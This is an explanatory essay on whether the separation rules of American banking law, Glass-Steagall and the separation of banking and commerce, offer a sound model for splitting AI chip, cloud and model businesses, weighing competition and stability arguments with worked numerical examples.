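# How well the banking separation analogy transfers to AI chips, cloud and models

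## What banking separation was meant to solve

Structural separation bars a company from owning both of two specified lines of business, rather than regulating how it behaves in them. The best-known American examples come from banking. Since 1933, federal law has separated banks, with varying strictness, from firms that deal in securities (stocks and bonds). An older and broader policy keeps banks and ordinary businesses under different owners. Some scholars and legislators now want a similar rule for artificial intelligence, to separate the companies that own chips and data centers from the companies that build AI models. Whether the comparison holds depends first on what the banking rules were for.

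AI products rest on several layers of technology, known together as the AI stack. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) lists four: chips, cloud computing (computing power rented out from large data centers), models and applications. It gives the example of ChatGPT, an application that runs on OpenAI's GPT models, which OpenAI trained largely on Nvidia chips in Microsoft's data centers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each work on all four layers: they design chips, rent out computing, offer models and own applications that use them. Microsoft and Nvidia have also invested in OpenAI, and both of them, along with Amazon and Google, have invested in Anthropic, another AI lab.

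*After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) proposes "A Glass-Steagall for AI" that would split this stack in two, using the 1930s breakup of the J.P. Morgan bank as its model. Glass-Steagall is the usual name for four sections of the US Banking Act of 1933. They separated commercial banks, which take deposits and make loans, from investment banks, which trade securities and underwrite them (sell new stocks and bonds to investors for the companies that issue them).

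Banking has two kinds of separation, and people often confuse them. Glass-Steagall separated commercial banking from investment banking. The separation of banking and commerce keeps a bank from owning a copper mine, and a supermarket from owning a bank. A proposal can easily use the name of one and the reasoning behind the other.

### Runs, insurance and the temptation to gamble

Both walls surround banks, which are unusually fragile businesses. A bank lends to homebuyers or factories for years at a time, using money that depositors can withdraw at any moment. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, nearly all of it loans, and owes its depositors 92. The remaining 8 is equity, the owners' stake, which absorbs the first losses. If everyone waits, the borrowers repay and there is enough for all. But a bank that must sell its loans in a hurry sells them at a discount, and if they fetch only 90, the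 last depositors to withdraw lose money. Anyone who suspects that others are about to withdraw therefore has good reason to withdraw first, so fear of failure can bring down a bank even if its loans are sound.

In the Depression this happened all over the country. Nearly 10,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Congress had set up the Federal Reserve in 1913 to lend to banks in this kind of trouble. But many small banks could not borrow from it, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Glass-Steagall Act* (2016) recounts, because they did not belong to the Federal Reserve System or had no assets that it would accept as collateral. Depositors withdrew their money, struggling firms sold securities at distressed prices, and the losses spread. The danger that one firm's failure will spread and disable a whole system, such as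 credit or payments, is now called systemic risk.

Deposit insurance addresses the root cause of bank runs. The Banking Act of 1933 created the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which collects money from banks and promises to repay depositors, up to a limit, if their bank fails. *Banking Act of 1933 (Glass-Steagall)*, an essay by Maues for the Federal Reserve's history site, gives the limit as $2,500 in January 1934, when the scheme began. It is now $250,000. Insured depositors have no reason to join a run, but they also have no reason to care what the bank does with their money. Economists call the result moral hazard, meaning that people take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss.

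Suppose that the bank above, with all 92 of its deposits now insured, can place a bet with even chances of gaining 20 or losing 30. On average the bet loses 5. Its outcomes fall on different people:

| | Bet wins | Bet loses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | +20 | −8 | +6 |
| Depositors | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Insurer | 0 | −22 | −11 |
| Everyone together | +20 | −30 | −5 |

If the bet wins, the assets grow to 120, the depositors' claim stays at 92, and the owners' stake rises from 8 to 28. If it loses, the assets shrink to 70. The owners lose their 8 and cannot lose more, so the insurer must cover the remaining 22. On average, the bet destroys 5, but the owners gain 6 because the insurer loses 11. Without insurance, the depositors would lose the 22, so they would have good reason to demand a higher interest rate or withdraw their money.

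The less the owners have at stake, the stronger the temptation. With equity of 20, they would stand to gain or lose 20 and would be indifferent; with more, they would refuse the bet. A government that wants to prevent such bets can therefore make owners put up more of their own money, or it can keep banks out of the businesses that offer them, as separation does. Congress strengthened capital rules after the bank failures of the 1980s, when moral hazard had become a problem again.

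Moral hazard was already familiar in 1933. Several states had tried deposit insurance, and Maues gives moral hazard as one reason those schemes failed. (Another was that local banks had all their loans in one place.) Still, the worked example explains why separation makes sense alongside deposit insurance better than it explains what Senator Carter Glass, its main author, intended. Glass had opposed deposit insurance for years when he introduced his banking bill in January 1932. Deposit insurance got into the bill because Representative Henry Steagall, who was thinking of small rural banks, made it a condition of his support. Glass wanted bank credit to go to industry, commerce and agriculture instead of speculation, whether or not the government insured deposits.

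### Commercial banks and investment banks

Glass could point to plenty of evidence from the Senate inquiry into the 1929 crash, known by the name of its chief counsel, Ferdinand Pecora. The inquiry found that large commercial banks had set up securities affiliates and used them to speculate in the banks' own stock and manipulate prices. Banks referred depositors who wanted neutral investment advice to these affiliates, which unloaded securities from their own holdings on them. A Richmond Fed book review quotes Senator Frederic Walcott, who sat on the committee that drafted Glass-Steagall, blaming the boom and bust on the "dangerous use of the resources of bank depositors".

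Congress answered with four bans. Section 16 barred national banks from underwriting or dealing in most securities, with an exception for government bonds. Section 21 barred securities firms from taking deposits. The other two sections closed ways around these bans. Section 20 barred banks in the Federal Reserve System from affiliating with companies "engaged principally" in securities, and Section 32 barred them from sharing directors with securities firms.

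Firms had a year to choose. J.P. Morgan & Co., which had done both kinds of business, kept the commercial bank, and some of its partners and employees left to set up Morgan Stanley. Together, the two firms could still offer every service the old firm had, as long as they stayed under separate ownership. The four sections did not limit the size of either firm. The Congressional Research Service says explicitly that the act was not designed to stop banks from becoming too big to fail, meaning so large that their creditors expect a government rescue.

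Regulators loosened the separation between banking and securities long before Congress repealed any of it. In the 1970s inflation pushed market interest rates well above the caps that the 1933 act had placed on bank deposits, and savers moved their money to funds run by securities firms. Large companies found that they could borrow more cheaply by selling short-term notes to investors than by going to a bank. Banks asked their regulators for permission to follow these customers into the securities business. Section 20 barred bank affiliates from being "engaged principally" in securities, and the regulators read this as allowing them to do some securities business. The Federal Reserve let bank holding companies (companies that own banks) run securities subsidiaries, as long as the otherwise forbidden business brought in no more than 5 to 10 percent of a subsidiary's revenue. In 1996 it raised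 the limit to 25 percent. Courts mostly upheld these decisions, and by 1999 the Federal Reserve had approved at least 41 of these subsidiaries.

That year Congress passed the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. It repealed only Sections 20 and 32 of Glass-Steagall, though people commonly say it repealed the whole law. Sections 16 and 21 remain in force in amended form, so a bank still may not underwrite corporate stock and a brokerage still may not take deposits. But one holding company may now own both a bank and a brokerage, subject to limits on the dealings between them.

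After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress restored a smaller barrier. The Volcker Rule, part of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, forbids banking companies from trading for their own profit or investing in hedge funds and private equity funds. As in the worked example, the aim is to keep banks from using the cheap funding that comes with a public safety net for high-risk trading. Omarova and Steele, in *Banking and Antitrust* (2024), consider the rule weakened by its many exemptions. Economists and lawyers still dispute whether the original separation made the system safer.

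### Banks and ordinary business

The separation of banking and commerce is much older. Khan's 2019 law review article, *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce*, traces it to the charter of the Bank of England in 1694. English merchants needed protection from a competitor that held a privilege from the state. American states copied the principle into their own banking laws, and Congress applied it to national banks in 1864. Between 1870 and 1910 the Supreme Court upheld it four times.

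A limit on what a bank may own does not stop a parent company from owning both a bank and a cannery. Transamerica, a conglomerate tied by ownership to Bank of America, was in insurance, oil and gas, fish canning, frozen foods and kitchen tools. The Federal Reserve tried to unwind the combination under antitrust law and lost in court in 1953. Congress responded with the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, which ordered any company controlling two or more banks to sell its other businesses within two years and to keep to banking and activities "closely related" to it. The act did not cover companies with only one bank. By 1970 the six largest American banks had each formed a one-bank holding company in order to go into commerce, and Congress extended the act to cover them.

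Lawmakers and regulators have also resisted commercial firms' attempts to enter banking. From 2005, Walmart, Home Depot and Target tried to acquire industrial loan companies, financial firms that can carry federal deposit insurance. Critics feared that Walmart would pressure its bank to overlook credit problems, and that Home Depot and Target would lend people money to buy the retailers' own goods. Walmart withdrew its application, and a regulatory moratorium stalled the other two.

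The separation of banking and commerce is also incomplete. The 1999 act let financial groups take private equity stakes in commercial companies, and JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley built large businesses in physical commodities such as crude oil, aluminum and electricity. Many of the biggest banks sold much of their commodities business after it drew public attention in 2013. *Tear Down This Wall* (Zywicki, 2026), a law professor's case for abolishing the separation, calls what remains "leaky and asymmetric" because technology companies now offer payments and loans without a bank charter, while banks still may not go into commerce.

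### Aims other than stability

The story of Transamerica has little to do with bank runs. Khan, who later headed the Federal Trade Commission, compared separations in railroads, banking, television and telecommunications and found six recurring reasons for them. Lawmakers wanted to remove conflicts of interest, stop firms from using protected profits in one market to pay for entry into another (cross-financing), make vital systems resilient, promote a diverse range of products, disperse private power, and have rules that officials could administer. The diversity goal comes from television and telecommunications, where regulators hoped for a wider choice of programs and news. The other five all appear in banking, though Khan's discussion of banking is mostly about its separation from commerce.

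Khan illustrates the conflict of interest with a J.P. Morgan that also runs a copper business. The bank could refuse loans to rival copper companies or charge them more, and it could lend to other firms only if they gave its copper business good terms. Over many loans, the bank could use this power to influence which copper companies grew, and perhaps how the whole industry developed, to suit its own interests. Khan compares this to what antitrust lawyers call foreclosure, which means shutting rivals out by denying or degrading an input or a route to customers that they need. Here the input is credit, so the harm could reach far beyond one market.

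One argument for separation was resilience, since a large loss in a commercial business could threaten the bank that owned it. When banks' commodity businesses were in the news, people asked what would happen if Morgan Stanley had an oil spill like BP's, with damages of $61.2 billion. Khan concedes that commerce is not always riskier than finance and that a bank with several kinds of business may be better diversified, which weakens this argument. A stronger argument is that a ban is easier to administer. Members of Congress accepted in 1956 that many banks would never abuse a commercial arm, but they doubted that supervisors could catch the ones that did, since a biased loan looks much like an ordinary business judgment. A flat ban spares officials from having to make that distinction, but it also forbids some harmless combinations.

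Lawyers usually treat bank regulation as a matter of safety and leave competition to antitrust law, but Omarova and Steele argue that banking law is itself an antimonopoly regime. Their argument starts from how banks create money. A bank that grants a loan credits the borrower's account, and the new deposit is money that the borrower can spend. The government backs that money with insurance and central bank lending, so banks hold something like a franchise from the state. A bank that could carry this advantage into other industries might come to dominate them. Separation keeps the subsidy inside the business for which the public granted it. The subsidy can spread beyond that business when a bank makes reckless bets with insured money, or when a cannery it owns can always get a cheap loan.

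The record of the 1956 act supports this reading well. The House report on the bill warned that a holding company's other businesses could gain a preferred position in obtaining credit, and it compared a monopoly over money with one over tobacco. This warning reflected a fear that went back to the Pujo Committee of 1912–13, which had shown how a few financiers controlled railroads, utilities and industrial firms through shareholdings and board seats. Even Zywicki agrees that the impulse was "largely political, not economic", but questions the case for separation today, because banks now compete across state lines and with technology firms, whereas a local bank in 1956 was often close to a monopoly.

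The antimonopoly reading is weaker for the 1933 separation of commercial and investment banking. Omarova and Steele find an antimonopoly purpose in Glass-Steagall because it distanced banks from the companies they financed and made it easier for small banks to compete. But the act's preamble refers to "undue diversion of funds into speculative operations", and Congress would probably have limited the size of banks if it had been set on dispersing financial power. Glass-Steagall mainly addressed resilience and conflicts of interest, specifically banks advising depositors to buy what their affiliates were selling. It also served to keep insured deposits from subsidizing securities trading, a form of cross-financing. The separation of banking and commerce is also meant to protect resilience, but its distinctive aims are to ensure fair access to credit, contain a public privilege and disperse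 economic power. Ease of administration counts in favor of both separations, though the history of the phrase "engaged principally" suggests that even a flat ban needs continuing interpretation.

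## The case for applying banking separation to AI

Advocates of separation in the AI stack make a competition argument and a stability argument. The first is that a company that both rents out computing and sells models has a motive to mistreat customers that make rival models. The second is that when chip and cloud companies own AI labs, or large stakes in them, investors and customers lose some of their power to stop wasteful building. The competition argument resembles the reasoning behind the separation of banking and commerce, while the stability argument is closer to the reasoning behind Glass-Steagall. One can accept either argument without the other, and they lead to somewhat different rules.

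### A supplier that competes with its customers

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) make the competition argument at length in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They write that a small group of entrenched companies controls the technology beneath a seemingly booming market for AI applications. According to figures that Ramzanali gathered in March 2026, Amazon, Microsoft and Google take 63 percent of the world's cloud revenue, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google take 88 percent of the revenue from foundation models, the general-purpose models on which applications run. Nvidia's share of the AI chip market may be as high as 95 percent, though that estimate dates from 2024. For comparison, Ramzanali (2025) puts the three largest American commercial banks at 35 percent of the market and the three largest airlines at 63 percent in *How to Regulate the Cloud*.

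The leading model makers also have close ties to the cloud companies. In January 2025, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. By Ramzanali's account, the study found that these deals had features of acquisitions and investments, including equity, shared revenue, some control, exclusive rights, commitments to spend money on the partner's cloud, and exchanges of information. At the time, Microsoft had put nearly $14 billion into OpenAI, and Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic.

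The simplest of three possible harms is self-preferencing, in which a platform owner favors its own products over those of rivals that depend on the platform. Each big cloud has a catalog of ready-to-use models: Amazon's Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and Google's Vertex AI. A hospital that already keeps its records on Azure will probably choose a model from Azure's catalog, because a model from elsewhere takes more work to set up. Microsoft decides which models the catalog includes, and if it profits from one of them, it has a reason to promote that model even when another would suit the hospital better.

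In August 2025, GPT-5 was available in this built-in form only on Azure, Gemini Pro only on Google Cloud, and the Claude 4 models only on Amazon's and Google's clouds. In every case, the cloud's owner had made the model or held a financial stake in its maker. But customers could install almost any model themselves, and all three catalogs also carried models from other companies. The pattern is also ambiguous, because if a lab has promised its model to one cloud, the others can't offer it even if they want to. Prices provide more direct evidence, since the FTC study found, according to Ramzanali, that cloud companies gave better prices to business partners, especially to labs in which they had invested.

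A cloud owner could also foreclose a rival lab by denying it the computing power it needs. Suppose a cloud company would earn 10 in profit by renting chips to an independent lab. The company also sells its own model, and would earn 30 if all of the lab's customers switched to it. If the company refuses to rent to the lab and half of those customers switch, it loses 10 and gains 15. A cloud company with no model to sell would lose the 10 and gain nothing.

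In general, refusal is profitable when the profit from customers who switch exceeds the lost profit on the rental. If the lab can easily rent from another cloud, few customers will switch and refusal won't be profitable. If chips are so scarce that someone else will immediately rent the ones the lab wanted, refusal costs almost nothing. Foreclosure is therefore most tempting when there are few clouds and a shortage of chips. The company can also deliver late instead of refusing outright.

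The FTC study documented one incident of roughly this kind. A large cloud company gave a startup lower priority for scarce chips to serve a big AI partner. This is evidence of actual harm to a customer, but it is a single case, and a cloud company with no stake in any lab might also have served its biggest customer first.

The third harm is information appropriation, when a supplier uses what it learns from serving a customer to compete with that customer. A cloud company can see from its billing records how much computing a customer buys and how fast its use is growing. It can spot a successful product early, build its own version and offer it to the same buyers. Companies have complained for years that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, copies its customers' products. The FTC study found that labs and cloud companies in the AI partnerships shared information, but a lab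 that agrees to share information with an investor differs from a customer whose supplier spies on it. For AI models, the evidence for this harm is weaker than the evidence for favorable prices.

A government could ban these practices without breaking up any company. Ramzanali's cloud blueprint would do this with neutrality rules that stop providers from giving preferred customers first access to scarce supplies or using customers' private data to copy their products. But companies would still have a motive to break such rules, and officials would have to work out why a particular shipment of chips went to one customer before another. Congress faced the same difficulty with biased loans in 1956. Narechania and Sitaraman argue more generally that rules set in advance will probably work better than antitrust cases brought after the harm. They also argue that AI is not changing too fast for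 such rules, because the basic organization of the industry is fairly stable even though models improve quickly.

### Where the cloud blueprint draws the line

The blueprint would separate cloud businesses that rent out computing from the businesses that depend on it. The first group consists of infrastructure as a service, which rents out servers and networks, and platform as a service, which adds tools for building and running software on them. The second group consists of AI models, AI applications and software as a service, meaning finished programs that customers use over the internet. Ramzanali keeps infrastructure and platform services together because the boundary between them is too blurred to enforce. Software as a service is in the second group because it relies on both and its market is less concentrated.

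Like Section 32 of Glass-Steagall, the proposal would restrict shared personnel. If AWS became a separate company, it could not share staff or board members with Amazon. This is meant to stop the two companies from exchanging information that could weaken competition. The separation would apply to cloud companies of every size. Because the big cloud companies each sell hundreds of products, an agency would decide which product categories fall on each side of the separation, but companies would have to separate without waiting for its decisions.

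The blueprint exempts private clouds, meaning computing that a company owns and uses for itself. Ramzanali acknowledges that this leaves some integrated companies intact, such as Meta, which builds data centers for its own AI. The exemption fits the competition argument well, since a company that doesn't rent out computing has no cloud customers to mistreat. It also spares the many ordinary businesses that run their own servers.

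Shareholders might not lose from a breakup. A parent company would sell its cloud business or distribute shares in it to them, and investors sometimes value a conglomerate at less than the sum of its parts. An independent AWS might also win customers that compete with Amazon and are reluctant to buy from it.

### The stability argument

Ramzanali's 2026 proposal for "A Glass-Steagall for AI" has a different aim, which is for AI labs and their suppliers to make investment decisions independently. A cloud company with no stake in any AI lab has to ask whether customers will pay enough to cover the cost of a data center before building it, and it has good reason not to depend on just one of them. A lab that wants more computing power has to persuade investors who do not profit from selling it chips. If either side is too optimistic, the other may refuse to go along.

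Common ownership weakens these checks. A company can build data centers because its own AI division expects to need them, and pay with profits from an older business such as search or online retail. A supplier that owns only part of a lab has a similar incentive, because the lab may spend some of the investment on the supplier's products. Ramzanali argues that speculation on models then drives demand for chips and cloud computing, so labs rushing to build larger models may order more capacity than anyone can use profitably. In March 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together expected about $700 billion in capital spending that year.

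This part of the case rests more on incentives than on observed differences between integrated and independent companies. Independent companies can overbuild too. Ramzanali himself warns about the heavily indebted "neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out AI computing. An advocate of separation could reply that CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, was never very independent, because both Nvidia and OpenAI have invested in it.

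The proposed rule is broad. Companies that develop AI models, or software that uses or embeds AI, could not own physical infrastructure such as data centers, chip factories and power plants. They also could not own the businesses that go with it, including cloud computing and chip design. They could still buy computing from a cloud company under an ordinary contract. The main examples of what would change are these:

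| Company | What would happen |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sells its dozens of stakes in AI model and application companies |
| OpenAI | Leaves data center ventures such as Stargate and sells its stakes in the chip designer AMD and in CoreWeave |
| Alphabet | Gives up Google Cloud and its chip, energy, connectivity and data center divisions |
| Amazon | Splits into AWS, with the chips, energy and data centers, and Amazon.com, which could keep the AI model Nova Act; AWS could not hold stakes in OpenAI or Anthropic |
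| Microsoft | Spins off its cloud business, Azure, with the data centers, chips and energy |
| SpaceX | Undoes its merger with the AI lab xAI, or gives up its plans for data centers in space |

As worded, this rule would also cover Meta's private data centers, which the 2025 blueprint exempts. Meta has no cloud customers to mistreat, so a government concerned only with competition could exempt those data centers. A government worried about overbuilding would have less reason to, since Meta can still build too many data centers for its own use.

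Ramzanali also considers a finer division, with separate owners for chips, cloud computing, models and applications. But he thinks separating models from applications may be too difficult at present. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code run on their owners' models, and he considers such combinations central to innovation in the industry.

Ramzanali cites IBM as evidence that separation can help a technology industry. In 1969, under pressure from the Justice Department and private antitrust suits, IBM began to sell software separately from its computers. He dates the start of the modern software industry to that decision, because independent companies could then compete to supply programs for IBM's machines. The Justice Department had wanted to break up the company but dropped its case 13 years after filing it.

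IBM is therefore a good precedent for opening a bundled product to competition, but a weaker one for structural separation, because it kept both its hardware and software businesses. The threat of a breakup may have encouraged IBM to unbundle, but the benefits that followed did not require separate owners. A supporter of neutrality rules could cite the same history.

### Jayapal's bank-style charter

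Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, released a framework for a National AI Charter Act on October 1, 2026. Her office says in *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026) that the framework combines the federal oversight, safety mandates and structural separation of national bank charters with the testing required for nuclear materials and dangerous weapons. A charter here is a license to operate that the government can put conditions on and revoke.

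Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes the separation most fully. Under Jayapal's proposal, a company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. Companies also could not hold stakes in one another, have interlocking executive boards or make exclusive bundling deals. An AI company worth at least $1 billion would need a charter from Congress, while a new federal authority would approve smaller companies. Charters would need renewal every ten years. Jayapal makes the competition argument that separation would keep chip and cloud companies from controlling the models that depend on them.

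A second wall would bar chartered AI companies from taking part in search or social media and from owning businesses in sectors that include retail, banking and pharmaceuticals. The split between infrastructure and AI systems is comparable to Glass-Steagall, since it divides two closely related businesses, but the second wall looks more like the separation of banking and commerce. In her Capitol Forum op-ed *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), Jayapal emphasizes the second wall. She says it would keep AI from being built into the internet's main platforms and from being trained on data from tracking their users, and she expects it to make room for other, more responsible models.

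Saxena (2026), in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*, reports that at a public event on December 1, 2026, someone asked Jayapal whether AWS, her district's best-known employer, would have to choose between its cloud infrastructure and its AI systems and divest one. Jayapal said it would, which is consistent with the rule Broadband Breakfast describes. Saxena makes the comparison with Glass-Steagall, but Jayapal's own model is the bank charter.

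Choosing between cloud and models might not be enough for Amazon. If AWS kept the cloud and handed its models to Amazon.com, Amazon.com would be an AI company with a retail business, which the second wall appears to forbid. Ramzanali's plan, by contrast, would let Amazon.com keep Nova Act. How the framework would treat Amazon is still unclear. It has not been introduced as a bill, and Broadband Breakfast points out that it leaves the term "AI company" undefined and gives no detail on how its limits would work for companies organized in different ways. Transamerica exploited a similar gap in banking law until Congress acted in 1956.

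### A family resemblance to banking

Sitaraman (2026), in *AI as a Public Utility*, offers a way around the obvious objection to all these proposals, that AI companies are not banks. He places banking in a large group of regulated industries that also includes railroads, electricity, telephones and, in earlier times, grain elevators and slaughterhouses. Lawmakers decided which businesses belonged by analogy, and he writes that the test was "more akin to having a family resemblance than to satisfying a checklist".

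Members of this family usually provide something that other businesses need to do their own work, and they tend to sell services, which customers cannot resell, instead of goods. Competition among them is often weak, perhaps because one or a few companies can supply the whole market most cheaply, or because customers find it hard to switch. Cloud computing has most of these features. Companies rent it to run other products, data centers are expensive to build, and moving to another cloud can mean rewriting software and retraining staff. Chips fit less well because they are goods, but a member of the family does not need to have every feature.

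By this test, AI infrastructure can belong to the same legal category as banking without having depositors or bank runs. Narechania and Sitaraman list structural separation among this body of law's tools for AI. Ramzanali cites the banking laws of 1933 and 1956, and laws that kept railroads out of coal mining and steamboats, as precedents for separating the cloud.

Belonging to the family does not determine which rule should apply, however. Sitaraman stresses that public utility regulation never followed a single blueprint for every industry. A government could respond to a powerful cloud company by regulating its prices or requiring equal access instead of separating its businesses. The case for separation depends on the conflict of interest between a supplier and the customers it competes with. A railroad that sells coal and also hauls its rivals' coal has this conflict, so it may be a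 better comparison for a cloud company than a bank is.

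## The case against the analogy

### No insured deposits

The most obvious difference between banks and AI companies is that AI companies hold no insured deposits. The Congressional Research Service describes the Glass-Steagall debate as a debate over which risks to allow inside firms that hold such deposits. Zywicki calls the arrangement a bargain in which banks get cheap, government-backed funding and accept limits on how they use it. Cloud companies and AI labs have not made that bargain.

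Suppose a cloud company takes the same bet as the bank in the earlier example, with even chances of gaining 20 or losing 30. Like the bank, it has assets of 100, but its equity is 92 and its debt is only 8. If it loses the bet, it still has 70, more than enough to repay its lenders, so the owners lose the full 30.

| | Insured bank (equity 8) | Cloud company (equity 92) |
|---|---|---|
| Owners if the bet wins | +20 | +20 |
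| Owners if the bet loses | −8 | −30 |
| Owners on average | +6 | −5 |
| Insurer on average | −11 | No insurer |

The cloud company's owners would turn the bet down without any law telling them to.

This comparison changes two things at once, since the cloud company has less debt as well as no insurance, and some AI companies, such as the neoclouds, borrow heavily. So suppose a data center company has the bank's equity of 8 and owes 92 to uninsured lenders. If it places the bet behind their backs, its owners still gain 6 on average, and the lenders lose 11. But lenders who see the bet coming will demand an extra 22 if it wins, to make up for the 22 they lose if it fails. The owners then have 6 left after a win and nothing after a loss. They started with 8, so they lose 5 on average, which is exactly what the bet destroys. Debt alone can create the temptation, but uninsured lenders have good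 reason to look for it and to charge for it or forbid it. (They have less reason if they expect a government rescue, which is possible even for a company without deposits.)

Advocates can reply that the law also separated banks from ordinary commerce long before federal deposit insurance existed. One aim was to prevent conflicts of interest like that of the bank with a copper business. A cloud company that sells models has the same kind of conflict.

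This reply succeeds for the competition argument but is weaker for the stability argument. If Microsoft builds a data center that nobody needs, its shareholders bear the loss, so advocates have to show that the losses would spread to people who had no say in the decision. The reply also doesn't cover the 1956 act's aim of containing a public privilege, because cloud companies have no privilege comparable to insured deposits.

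### Did separation work for banks?

The analogy also assumes that separation did some good in banking. One reason for Glass-Steagall was the belief that banks had sold bad securities to a trusting public. Kroszner and Rajan (1994), in *Is the Glass-Steagall Act Justified?*, tested this by comparing securities that commercial banks underwrote before the act with those that investment banks underwrote. If conflicts of interest had led commercial banks to fool the public, their securities should have performed worse. They found no evidence of this. They concluded that investors knew about the conflict and allowed for it, so the banks could sell only high-quality securities.

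Kroszner and Rajan's follow-up paper, *Organization Structure and Credibility* (1995), found that investors paid more for securities underwritten by banks that kept underwriting internally separate from lending, before any law required it. None of this evidence clears the affiliates that the Pecora inquiry caught unloading their own holdings on depositors, because a comparison of overall performance can favor the banks even if some of them cheated.

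Evidence from the 1990s is less favorable to the banks. *Are universal banks better underwriters?*, a European Central Bank study, covers about 4,000 corporate debt securities from the years when regulators were loosening Glass-Steagall. Securities underwritten by banks' subsidiaries were more likely to default than those underwritten by independent investment houses. The difference was clearest for riskier securities and in the first years after a bank entered the business. According to the Congressional Research Service, the study found no sign of the self-dealing of the 1920s. The banks seem to have underestimated risk to win market share, and a new underwriter not owned by a bank might have done the same.

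Many people blame the 2008 financial crisis on the partial repeal of Glass-Steagall in 1999. To test this, the Congressional Research Service asks which activities caused the large losses and whether the old law would have stopped them. Most of them it would not have stopped:

- Banks lost money on home mortgages, but mortgage lending is ordinary banking, which the law had always allowed.
- Banks could also hold securities backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies. Section 16 limited their purchases of other mortgage securities, but it was in force both before and after 1999.
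- Lenders that were not banks could make bad mortgages and sell them to investment banks, which turned them into securities. Glass-Steagall had never prevented this.
- Investors rushed to withdraw from money market funds after one fund lost money on a securities firm's debt. That firm did not need to have a bank as an affiliate for this to happen.

The Congressional Research Service concludes that repeal was probably not the primary cause of the housing boom and bust. It also cites an argument by Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve chair during the crisis, that the old law would have made it harder to respond. JPMorgan, for example, could not have bought the failing investment bank Bear Stearns.

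Others disagree, including the law professor Arthur Wilmarth, whose 2020 book *Taming the Megabanks* is subtitled *Why We Need a New Glass-Steagall Act*. Thomas Hoenig, then vice chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, argued in 2013 that repeal let the aggressive culture of securities trading displace the more cautious one of commercial banking, so that firms inside the public safety net took more risk and borrowed more. McDonald (2016), in a paper for the Cato Institute, quotes testimony by the journalist Robert Kuttner that repeal had allowed "super-banks" to recreate the conflicts of interest of the 1920s by lending to speculators, packaging the loans into securities and selling them, and collecting fees at every step.

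The Congressional Research Service makes the stronger argument about what caused the crisis, because it can name the activities that produced the losses. Repeal may still have made the crisis worse. The European Central Bank study gives that view some support, though it examined corporate debt, not mortgages. Comparisons between countries are inconclusive. Canada never separated its banks this way and had less banking instability than the United States in both the 1930s and 2008, but other countries with few restrictions had banking crises in the 1990s. American history can't isolate the effect of separation either, because the 1933 act that separated the banks also introduced deposit insurance.

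Zywicki goes further and argues against separating banking from commerce at all. Congress passed the 1956 act, he writes, after finding little evidence of actual abuse by Transamerica or anyone else. He also points to industrial loan companies, the exception through which BMW, Toyota and General Motors have owned lenders. Some industrial loan companies with purely financial owners have failed, but none with a commercial owner has ever cost the deposit insurance fund money. (The center that published Zywicki's paper receives money from companies on both sides of the issues it covers.)

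This is decent evidence about safety, but it has little bearing on fairness to rivals. A carmaker's bank can be sound and still treat buyers of other cars badly. Zywicki answers that borrowers today have many other sources of credit, so a bank that discriminates will lose business. He accepts that the danger was real when a town had only one or two banks. The concentrated cloud market looks more like that town than like modern banking, so his reasoning gives advocates of separation some support, even though he wants to abolish it in banking. Kroszner and Rajan's result has a similar limit, because an investor who distrusted a bank in the 1920s could buy a different bond. A lab that distrusts its cloud company can leave only if another one has chips to spare.

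### What a wall might destroy

The first argument for leaving AI companies integrated is that engineers who know what the next model will need can design a chip for it, and model builders who know the chip can make better use of it. Google designs both its Gemini models and the chips it calls Tensor Processing Units. Amazon bought the chip designer Annapurna Labs for $350 million and now makes its own AI chips, which Anthropic uses. Microsoft designed its Maia 100 chip in partnership with OpenAI.

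Two of these examples also support the other side. Microsoft does not own OpenAI outright, and Amazon does not own Anthropic, so companies can evidently work together on chips under a contract. But in both cases the cloud company had invested billions in the lab, and the proposals for separation would forbid such stakes. A chip designer might share its plans less freely with a lab in which it had no stake.

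These examples show that companies value the arrangement, but they don't show how much it saves. Measuring that would require comparing the cost of running a model on a chip designed alongside it with the cost on an independent company's chip, then subtracting any savings two separate companies could have achieved by contract. Ramzanali's cloud blueprint discusses what shareholders might gain from a breakup but doesn't estimate the engineering gains that might be lost.

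A second possible gain from common ownership is lower prices. Suppose that each unit of an AI service requires computing that costs 20 to supply, and that the number of units customers buy is 100 minus the price. A company that owns both the cloud and the model earns the most by charging 60. It sells 40 units and makes 40 on each, or 1,600 in total. If the cloud and the model instead have separate owners, each without competitors, the cloud company does best by charging the lab 60. The lab adds its own markup and charges 80, so customers buy 20 units. The cloud company earns 800 and the lab 400, for a total of 1,200, so the two companies together earn less than the single company did, and customers pay more. Economists call this double marginalization.

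Competition between clouds would reduce double markups by pushing the price of computing down toward its cost. A contract could also eliminate them, for example through a fixed fee with a low price per unit, or a large volume discount. But the blueprint's neutrality rules would ban volume discounts and discounts for committed spending, on the grounds that they keep customers from moving to competitors. A government that adopted both the separation and the neutrality rules could therefore cause double markups and ban one of the usual remedies.

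A different difficulty for the competition argument is that the biggest labs already buy computing from several suppliers. According to Ramzanali's blueprint and the news reports it cites, by mid-2025 OpenAI was a customer of CoreWeave as well as a partner of Microsoft. It had also joined with Oracle in Stargate, a venture to build data centers exclusively for OpenAI, and reached a cloud deal with Google, whose models compete directly with OpenAI's.

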